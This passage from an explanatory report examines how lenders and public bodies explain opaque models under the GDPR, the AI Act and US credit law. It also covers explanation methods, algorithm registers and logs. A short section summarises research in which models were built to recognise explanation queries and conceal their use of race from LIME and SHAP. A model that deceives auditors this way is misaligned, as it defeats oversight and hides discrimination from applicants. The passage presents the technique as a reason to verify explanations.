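Austrian law ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that this is incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

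The company therefore no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. The arrangement resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal for disclosure in stages. It would have worked well for the first Epic sepsis model, whose weights an expert could have read in an afternoon. With the lender's network, the judge could not identify the criteria any better than the lender's engineers can.

### The proposed rewording of Article 22

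The right to meaningful information depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, so a narrower Article 22 would also mean fewer explanations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission wanted to word it as permission for companies to make solely automated decisions under specific conditions, and to clarify that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

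The member states' governments have partly resisted. In May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a draft that restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and keeps the point about human decision-makers only in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reads this as preserving the approach of the SCHUFA ruling and regrets it, because companies would lose a useful clarification and data protection authorities would gain more say over what the article means.

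The May draft would also affect the right of access, which CK used. A company could refuse a request as excessive if it can show that the person made it with abusive intent, for example by offering to withdraw it in return for some benefit. This should not affect someone who only wants to know why a lender turned them down. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiations between them can start only then.

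### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. If the person asks, the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

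Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a human takes with a system's help, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a clerk confirm each refusal. But unlike the GDPR, it covers only AI, and the Act's definition excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. If staff at Dun & Bradstreet chose the equal weights themselves, CK might have no claim under Article 86. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

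The duty falls on the deployer, the company that uses the system. This brings back the problem that the SCHUFA ruling solved, since a bank that buys scores may know nothing about how the vendor's model works. The bank can explain the role of the score ("we refuse everyone below 0.5") without help, but explaining the main elements of the decision may require information that only the vendor has, or that nobody has. The EU institutions have agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027, so courts are unlikely to settle these questions soon.

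### Specific reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, often from a standard list with entries such as "balances too high compared to credit limits". The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

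Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason because it looks strange. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so in the letter. But the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the applicant cannot tell whether their residence was too short or too long.

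The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the rule, addressed machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not base credit decisions on a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. The second circular, from 2023, told lenders not to pick the nearest entry on the standard list when the real reason was something else. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

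Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the 67 documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the CFPB is still reviewing the documents. In the meantime, it does not enforce or rely on them.

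The withdrawal did not remove the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Neither makes an exception for complex models. A refused applicant could still argue that a lender which cannot identify its principal reasons has broken the rule. But lenders no longer have a clear warning from the regulator, and applicants no longer have a regulator committed to that reading.

The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If such a record came from another company's report and contributed to the refusal, the lender must name that company. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027 by requiring banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show a refused customer all the data that the AI used, and offer a way to correct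 mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. A list of all 300 inputs to the lender's network would let the applicant find a wrong entry, but it would not show her which inputs mattered.

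| Duty | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company that produced the decision, or a score on which another company draws strongly | Solely automated, with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Based on output from listed high-risk AI systems, with or without human involvement | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
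| US Regulation B | The lender | Refusals of credit, with or without a computer | The specific principal reasons, usually up to four |

### What would have changed the result

The CJEU's suggestion, to say what change in the data would have changed the result, is known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for exactly this purpose in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A program looks for the smallest change to the person's record that reverses the decision:

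minimise distance(x, x′), subject to p(x′) ≥ 0.5

Here x is the real record, x′ an altered one, and p the model's probability of repayment.

If the applicant whom the invented lender refused had not missed a payment, her probability would have been 0.80 instead of 0.475, and the lender would have approved the loan. She would also have passed, but only just, with the missed payment and an income of 31,250 euros instead of 30,000. Which of these counterfactuals is "smallest" depends on how the program compares euros with missed payments. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and missed payments by 0.5, the extra income is a change of 0.125 and the missed payment a change of 2, so the program would report the change in income.

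If the missed payment is a clerk's mistake, the first answer shows her what to correct. If it is real, she can't undo it, but the second answer shows her how close she came. An applicant who hears only about income might never find out that a wrong entry also counted against her.

Counterfactuals are useful for explaining an opaque model because they can be exactly true. The lender only has to rerun the network with the changed input to check one. But choosing which one to report is difficult, because with 300 inputs there may be dozens of small changes that would each have led to approval. Nothing in the method prevents the lender from reporting the least embarrassing one.

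Some altered records also describe people who could not exist. If a program sets the number of missed payments to zero but leaves the months since the last missed payment at five, the network's output for that record means little. The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model had to write rules to avoid this problem.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan add, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), that a change in a record is not the same as an action a person can take. An applicant who changes jobs to earn 1,250 more will also have spent less time with her employer, which may lower her score again. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

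### Dividing the score among its causes

American lenders have to name principal reasons, so they need to rank the factors. The most popular method is based on an idea that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Applied to a model, it splits the gap between one person's score and the average score into a contribution from each of that person's features.

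In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, w(x − mean). Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 40,000 and an average of 0.4 missed payments. The average score z is then 0.8 × 4 − 1.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.6. The refused applicant's income contributes 0.8 × (3 − 4) = −0.8, and her missed payment contributes −1.5 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.9. Together they account for the difference between the average score of 1.6 and her score of −0.1. The missed payment is the first reason for the refusal, followed closely by her income.

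Lenders used this calculation before explaining AI became common. Under the commentary on Regulation B, which doesn't use Shapley's name, a lender may choose the principal reasons by picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may also compare her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose that group averages an income of 35,000, 1.1 missed payments and a score of 0.15. Her income now contributes 0.8 × (3 − 3.5) = −0.4 and her missed payment −1.5 × (1 − 1.1) = +0.15. She has slightly fewer missed payments than this group's average, so her income is the only reason left to give in the letter.

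The scorecard is as readable as a model can be, yet there are two lawful explanations of why it refused the applicant. Anyone who knows the formula can see that both describe the same calculation relative to different baselines. If the model were opaque, the applicant would have only the explanation she was given and could not see this.

### Why the methods come apart for complex models

When features interact, a feature has no single weight to multiply by its value. Shapley's method therefore reveals the person's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected score.

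A hypothetical credit model refuses applicants (score −1) only if they both earn less than 35,000 and have missed a payment, and approves everyone else (score 1). Half of all applicants earn less than 35,000, a fifth have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated.

| What is known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| Low income | 0.6 |
| Missed payment | 0 |
| Both | −1 |

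If income comes first, it moves the score by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If it comes second, it moves the score by −1 − 0 = −1, so the average is −0.6. The missed payment moves the score by −0.8 or −1.6, an average of −1.2. By this account, the missed payment counted twice as much as her income.

A counterfactual explanation of the same refusal gives her income and her missed payment equal weight, since a higher income or a clean record would each have been enough for approval. A third type of method measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. It would show that her income had no influence, because the score does not change with income between 30,000 and 34,999. All three methods are correct about something. The Shapley ranking also depends on other applicants. If a fifth of applicants had low incomes and half had missed payments, her income would count twice as much as the missed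 payment, although neither the model nor her record had changed.

The lender's network has 300 inputs, which gives 2^300 sets of features to consider, or about 2 × 10^90, so programs estimate the shares from a sample. A faster method gives exact values for boosted trees like those in Rotterdam's model, but for networks in general the figures are approximations. The program also has to fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed. If it takes them from random applicants, it creates improbable combinations of features. If it takes them only from similar applicants, a feature that the model does not use can receive a share because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Specialists still disagree about which problem is worse.

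LIME's explanations, in turn, can change with the choice of which cases count as similar.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues investigated how often this matters in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods, including LIME and a Shapley method, on four datasets, one of them on German loan applicants. One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common. If two methods each give four reasons for a refusal and agree on two, the score is 0.5. Stricter measures also require the same order, or the same direction of influence.

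Researchers found that methods for explaining a model's decisions often disagreed, and many of the data scientists they asked chose between conflicting explanations by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. A lender listing four reasons for a refusal could therefore list different ones depending on which respectable method it used. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to give the principal reasons, and harder still with a duty to describe the principles "actually applied".

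### Checking an explanation against the model

A lender may also want its explanations to be wrong, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how it could make them so. LIME and SHAP query a model with large numbers of artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers built models that recognised such records and used a harmless feature to decide them, but decided real people's cases by a sensitive attribute such as race. The explanations named the harmless feature and often missed the sensitive one. CK's experience suggests that an explanation can also fail to match the real calculation when nobody has designed it to mislead.

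The applicant cannot detect a false explanation herself, but an authority can if the lender has kept a full trace. The authority reruns the network on her record without the missed payment, and if the output isn't the 0.80 stated in the letter, the explanation is false. This check works however opaque the network is. Shapley shares are harder to verify because the authority would have to use the same comparison group and the same method of filling in features, and would still get slightly different numbers from a different sample.

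The best argument for making counterfactual explanations a legal minimum is probably that, although they contain little information, anyone with access to the model can check whether they are true. That check does not protect the applicant from a true explanation that the lender chose for its own convenience. To find out whether a different address would also have changed her result, the authority would have to test that too, then the other inputs, and then combinations of inputs that change the result only together.

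## Public registers and compulsory logs

An authority can rerun a refused applicant's case only if the lender has kept the necessary records. The EU's AI Act will soon make some of these records compulsory. Several governments also publish registers of the algorithms that public bodies use, and researchers have begun to test what people can learn from these registers.

### The AI Act's duties, article by article

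The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, hiring and deciding on public benefits, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation on the design, data and tests, and keep it up to date | Mainly traceability |
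| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Traceability |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers what they need to interpret the output and use it properly | Visible criteria, on a strict reading |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | Control, and visible criteria on a strict reading |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months | Traceability and control |
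| 49 | Provider, and deployers that are public authorities | Register in an EU database | Knowing that the system exists and who answers for it |

Article 11 comes closest to requiring written criteria. The documentation must describe the system's general logic, what it is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The invented lender could write that its network minimises prediction errors on past loans and rank the 300 inputs by average importance, as Rotterdam did in its internal evaluations, but it could not explain what any of the network's 100,601 numbers is for. The documentation goes to the authorities, so an applicant would not see it.

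The logs must record events that help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale, and let deployers check how it is running. *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents these contents as the minimum for every high-risk system. They include the "reference database", which a credit model does not have.

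A lender could therefore log only each score and software fault and argue that it has complied. Nobody could replay a refusal from such a log, because it would lack the applicant's inputs and the model version. The inputs would take up little storage. At four bytes per number, 300 inputs take up 1,200 bytes, so 100,000 decisions need 120 megabytes. Privacy is a better reason than storage to limit the log, since a log that allows a replay also contains every applicant's financial record.

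Six months is also a short time to keep logs. In CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's first finding in her favour and the EU court's ruling. A company that had deleted its logs after six months could not have shown either court what its system had calculated. The Act does require the period to suit the system's purpose, though, and other laws may require a longer one.

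Whether Article 13 requires visible criteria depends on the meaning of "interpret". On a weak reading, a bank can interpret 0.475 if it knows the number is an estimated probability of repayment and how often such estimates are wrong. On a strict reading, it must also know the criteria behind the number, which would rule out the lender's network. The weak reading is more plausible, because the article requires explanatory information about an output only "where applicable". Article 14 likewise requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly with the tools available, and a person can override or stop a system without knowing its criteria. Only Article 86, the right to an explanation, clearly requires the reasons behind a decision.

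The lender's scorecard might escape all of these duties. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines name linear and logistic regression as methods that do not count as AI. It makes sense to require less paperwork for two weights and a constant than for a neural network, but the Act would not address the fact that a readable model can still have an untraceable history, like the scorecard in the old spreadsheet.

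### The amended timetable

The Act's duties for the uses in Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 14 and 26 start to apply to the uses in Annex III |
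| 2 August 2028 | The same articles start to apply to AI in the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, even if the systems are older |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two starting dates. Private companies have no equivalent of the 2030 deadline. For systems already on the market when the duties start, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the new logs. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new loans would count as such a change.

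The date for registration is also unclear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty in Article 49 is in Section 5, which kept the general date of 2 August 2026. A provider could argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, which is postponed.

The amendments also reduce what companies must document and publish. Small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, may fill in a simplified documentation form. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it and name the exemption. It no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds, so the public can find out that it claimed an exemption but not how it justified the claim. National authorities can ask for its full assessment.

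### A Dutch register entry, field by field

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first public algorithm registers in September 2020. The UK introduced a recording standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. One survey counted 34 registers in the EU by 2025.

Rotterdam's entry for its welfare fraud model is called "Re-examining benefit recipients". The Dutch standard groups its fields under general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. The table lists the main fields and what an accurate entry for this model would contain in each.

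| Field | What belongs there for Rotterdam's model |
|---|---|
| Organisation and contact | The City of Rotterdam, with an address for questions |
| Status and dates | In use from 2017, paused in 2021, later abandoned |
| Goal and impact | Choosing which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate |
| Human intervention | Investigators decide whether a recipient has broken the rules |
| Risk management and impact assessments | How often the model is wrong about women, migrants and other groups |
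| Legal basis | The Dutch welfare law |
| Data | 315 variables, among them age, gender and caseworkers' comments |
| Technical functioning | 500 decision trees that a learning algorithm fitted to past investigations |
| Metadata | The language and the version of the standard |

In the real entry, the city wrongly denied using age, the model's most important variable. Officials fill in these fields as free text about their own organisation, and nobody outside it has to check them. The entry also did not help the people the model had selected, because the national register opened only after the city had paused the model.

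Even an accurate entry under the Dutch standard could have left out one of the model's worst faults, which was how few young people its training data included. The standard has a single data field for both the training data and the facts the model uses about each new person. A standard that nine European cities developed together has a separate field for training data and an optional one for bias in it. But participation is voluntary, and these fields are also free text.

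### Germany's fields without contents

Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues audited the two closest substitutes. MaKI, whose name means "marketplace of AI opportunities", lists systems in public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) presents 1,305 AI projects, mainly from research and industry. They turned the requirements of a detailed proposal for a German register into checklists and compared each item with what any visitor could see on the two websites. They marked an item "no access" if an outsider could not tell whether the platform met it.

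| Goal | Platform | Yes | Partly | No | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed information on each system | MaKI | 25 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| | PLS | 23 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks on the submitted data | MaKI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | PLS | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Traceability and reporting duties | MaKI | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| | PLS | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The top row makes MaKI look better than it is. The auditors gave it a "yes" for having a field on data protection impact assessments, but that field was empty in every entry they analysed. Each item also counts equally, so a missing logo lowers the total as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the totals as overall grades.

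The "no access" column is more informative because it shows that outsiders could not find out whether anyone reviews MaKI's entries, how soon a new system has to be listed, or whether the platform keeps old versions of an entry. Without old versions, a person who contests a decision from 2025 cannot show what the authority said about its system at the time.

In May 2026 MaKI listed 115 active systems, just over a third of the total, and 205 that were planned or being phased out. Participation is voluntary. The auditors found no systems listed by the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German police forces use AI. They conclude that MaKI mostly helps authorities exchange ideas.

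### Canada's 409 systems

Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems it lists. They counted the answers in fields such as status, developer and main users, then coded the descriptions by theme. Their coding scheme came from an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the algorithm's data, type of support and uncertainty, the surrounding bureaucracy, and the discretion left to staff. The lead researcher coded the entries and settled doubtful cases with three colleagues. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are firmer evidence than the themes.

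| What the entries show | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Mainly for government employees | 86.3% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Does not specify its data practices | 24.4% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% |
| Developed by an outside vendor | 38.1% |

The first figure makes the systems in the register look more harmless than they are, because it describes who operates them rather than whom they affect. Border officers are government employees, but one of their agency's systems, Fuzzy Search, flags high-risk travellers and goods. Its entry lists 28 banks of personal information as sources, more than any other system in the register uses, and includes a requirement that the data be "properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked". The entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether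 a flag is a hint or automatically leads to a search.

Das and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. Departments rarely described how they train staff to recognise a system's mistakes. Some admitted uncertainty by calling a system a pilot, but many did not mention possible errors, even for tasks such as classification. In the entry for a tool that checks identity documents, the department promises results "when certain criteria are met", which the researchers criticise as a blanket phrase.

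They call these gaps "bureaucratic silences" and argue that the register presents AI as reliable tooling when it should present decisions that people can contest. This is a persuasive criticism of the form, which has fields for capabilities and results but none for training or appeals. It is weaker as evidence about the departments, since officials who fill in every field have not necessarily concealed the information that the form leaves out.

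Missing systems are a more serious problem. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, is not listed under that name, although lawyers and researchers have discussed it for years.

### Useful lists and ticked boxes

The main argument for registers is that nobody can question a system without knowing that it exists. The Occupy activists described by Faraj and colleagues knew about Twitter's trending list, but most welfare recipients and travellers do not know that a model has scored them. Canada's register lists each system's name, the responsible organisation and often the vendor. It also lets researchers study the government as a whole. Das and colleagues, for example, counted 46 systems from Microsoft and compared that dependence with the government's talk of "sovereign AI". They could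 identify Chinook's absence as a problem only because an official list existed.

Registers can also improve the organisations that fill them in. Peljto and colleagues summarise a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), which found that registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. These questions are easiest to ask before a system launches, which is a reason to register systems while they are still in development. The Dutch standard allows this but does not require it.

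Critics reply that a register lets an authority look accountable with little effort. Cath and Jansen (2022) warned of "ethics theater" because the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial services and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Amsterdam has since begun to fill that gap by registering Smart Check. Nieuwenhuizen's findings are harder to rebut. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights, and the watchdogs meant to use the register found it of limited value. In Canada, another study found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

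The evidence supports both sides because it concerns different functions. Registers work fairly well as lists where organisations take part, but poorly as sources of detail about risk. Compulsory registration would help with the blank pages, but someone would still have to check the entries for false or empty phrases. Such checks can be simple. An inspector with access to the model could have tested Rotterdam's claim about age by changing one recipient's age and running the model again. A single changed score would have refuted the claim.

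The EU database will be compulsory, but it will also have large gaps. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will be registered in a section closed to the public, so Europeans will probably learn less about a system like Fuzzy Search than Canadians can. A private bank does not have to register its use of a credit model, because the duty to register falls on the model's provider. A credit applicant has to rely on Article 26, which requires the bank to tell her that it uses such a system.

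### How record-keeping changes an organisation

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption, common to registers and logs, that an organisation can describe its work without changing it. The paper builds on Philip Agre's 1993 theory that computers can track an activity only after somebody has reorganised it into units they can record.

Suppose the invented lender wants to log why its clerks overrule the network. It must define overruling and reduce the clerks' reasons to a list, say "new information", "data error" and "other". It adds a compulsory menu to the software, and a manager reviews the totals each month. The clerks soon notice that "other" leads to questions and "new information" does not, so the log, though complete, now partly records which answer causes the least trouble.

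To see whether such effects occur, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through an online panel and kept the first 100 who reported relevant work.

| Finding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It keeps some records by hand | 47% |
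| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade the record-keeping | 23% |
| The organisation uses the records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It has to record information that it would rather not record | 16% |

Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in the organisation, 50 called them positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or took documentation more seriously. Others described people who worked less actively, became depressed, or disliked the "Orwellian feeling". One respondent had seen colleagues alter large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit.

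These figures show that the effects exist, but they don't establish how common they are. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were partly reporting on their colleagues' motives. The survey also provides little evidence of how people will behave under the AI Act in particular, because only 31% said that their organisation kept records to comply with the law, while 74% mentioned monitoring or improving the system.

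Automatic logging makes it harder to leave something out, but the story of the altered records shows that people can also change a log later, and Article 12 does not specify how companies must prevent this. One well-known technique calculates a digest for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's digest. If someone alters entry 500, its digest no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Recalculating the whole chain to hide the change produces a different final digest, which an auditor can detect if they kept a copy of the original. Employees could still enter false information in the first place, but they could not rewrite it for an inspection without such an auditor being able to tell.

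The use of logs against staff is harder to prevent by technical means. For systems that identify people by their faces, the Act requires the log to name those who verified each match, so the log can also be used to judge their performance. If a lender ranks its clerks by how often they overrule the model, the cautious ones will stop doing so. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers. These would help oversight as well as the staff, because people who are afraid to disagree with the model are less likely to correct its errors.

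### Would a perfect entry reduce opacity?

If the lender were a public bank and its officials completed every field of a register truthfully, the register would list the network's 300 inputs, describe the training data, give error rates for each group of applicants, and name a person who answers questions. This would remove a lot of secrecy. An applicant could then object that the bank should not consider where she shops, or point out that the model is wrong twice as often about people like her.

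She still cannot find out what the network relied on when it refused her, because the officials do not know either. The list of inputs narrows the possibilities only a little, because the network may infer an excluded fact from the listed ones.

If the entry also links to the trained model and suitable test records, outsiders can run experiments like those on Rotterdam's model. The experiments, rather than the register itself, would reduce the opacity somewhat. The bank, by contrast, could publish the scorecard's criteria in one line of the entry.

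A register could at least make opacity harder to overlook. The Dutch standard requires officials to indicate whether a system is self-learning, but that label fits both the lender's scorecard and its network. It would be more useful to require officials to state the model's criteria or admit that they cannot, and in that case to report the accuracy of a readable model, as Rudin proposes. Officials could fill this in with empty phrases too, but a department head who has to sign a statement that the department does not know why a model selects people might ask for a readable model before buying an opaque one.

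## How organisations work with models their staff cannot explain

Some organisations knowingly use a model they cannot explain because it works better than the readable models they have tried. They then need other ways to control its mistakes. Researchers have watched staff at a Danish government agency and an American hospital deal with this problem. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be justified in relying on such a model.

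### Limits around the model at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 employees and keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab to help process the growing number of documents. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines eight of the lab's projects, using interviews, project records and the field diaries of a co-author whose doctorate the agency half funded.

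Staff at the agency wanted to be able to explain their systems, but a data scientist said the lab would choose a black-box model if it performed clearly better, and then work on explaining it. The lab used neural networks to check whether documents were signed. It used boosted trees, the method behind Rotterdam's welfare model, to look for signs of fraud among newly registered companies.

Asatiani and colleagues describe the agency's approach as envelopment. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot's arm can reach, which factories mark on the floor and keep people out of. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, applied the idea to AI. An organisation that envelops a model leaves its criteria hidden but restricts what the model can encounter and what it can do. The agency used four kinds of limit:

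| Limit on | What the agency did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Put a filter in front of the signature model that rejects anything except images of paper documents | An outside tester had submitted a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model judged it to be a signed document |
| Training data | Ruled out models that keep learning from new cases, and retrained its models periodically with the help of case workers | Unchecked data could introduce bias without anyone noticing |
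| Inputs | Rotated photographs of identity documents to get a more reliable reading | The software that reads them was sensitive to the angle of the picture |
| Outputs | Had the signature model report probabilities, and had a case worker look at the document | The case worker can see whether the signature is there |

Robbins's framework also includes limits on a system's purpose. Asatiani and colleagues did not hear staff discuss these, probably because the law already prescribed what each system was for.

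The limit on training data can leave a model out of date. A case worker recalled a period when many bakeries had committed fraud, and other departments wanted a model that would find more cases like those. By then the fraudsters had moved on to flowers or computers. A model that cannot learn by itself will keep flagging bakeries until somebody retrains it, so the agency depends on case workers to notice when the type of fraud changes.

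Case workers also had some control over models in use. For some models they could raise or lower the threshold for a warning, and they could "mute" a model. They muted one model when its output was too poor to use, and the lab took it down and retrained it. According to a team leader, this power did a lot to make staff accept the technology. A steering committee decided which models went into use.

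Staff can adjust a model's threshold without knowing its criteria. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new companies are fraudulent. At a threshold of 0.5, the fraud model flags 60 companies, including 15 of the fraudulent ones. At 0.3, it flags 150, including 18 of the fraudulent ones. A case worker can decide whether finding three more frauds is worth 90 more investigations. But somebody must first measure how many frauds the model misses by investigating some companies that it did not flag.

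The signature model is the agency's best example because a person can check its output at a glance. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can say that it has no signature. The case worker does not need to know how the network reached its output, because the missing signature is a sufficient reason. A prediction of fraud is much harder to check. The case worker can investigate the company and may find independent evidence, but still cannot say why the model flagged this company and not another. Rotterdam's welfare recipients were in the same position as the company.

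The team leader also pointed out that, in court, the agency only has to document the human's decision, since a person is always involved. This is reasonable when the case worker has reasons independent of the model's score, but if they merely confirm the score, the documented decision hides the model's role.

The study shows that an agency can work this way, but not how well it works. Asatiani and colleagues report no error rates from before and after the limits were set, and could not study long-term effects. They also warn organisations to look hard for a readable model before enveloping an opaque one. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2025) also treat inscrutable AI partly as a problem of organisational learning. This fits the experience of a case worker at the agency, who said that helping to retrain a model had given him a much better understanding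 of it.

### Three radiology departments and their tools

Checking a diagnosis takes years of training. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital from January 2019. The researchers observed them for more than 500 hours over ten months, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

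The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. They formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result. All three tools used neural networks, had good published test results and produced results without explanations. In each department, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's initial opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| Diagnosis | What the tool showed | What radiologists usually did when they disagreed |
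|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules on a CT scan | Examined each marked spot again, then accepted or overruled the result |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious areas on a mammogram | Took a quick look and dismissed the result |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their own estimate |

Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the way the lung radiologists checked the tool's results. A radiologist would zoom in on the marked spot, change the contrast, compare older scans, and scroll through the neighbouring layers of the image, because a blood vessel continues from one layer to the next whereas a nodule stops abruptly. In one case the tool marked three spots that the radiologist had not flagged. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He still did not know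 why the tool had marked them, but like the Danish case workers, he had his own reasons for his decision.

The other two departments had less opportunity or reason to do this. Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their hardest task was judging whether an abnormality was malignant, and the tool hardly helped because it outlined areas without explaining why. After it had marked harmless tissue for years, most of the radiologists considered it a waste of time.

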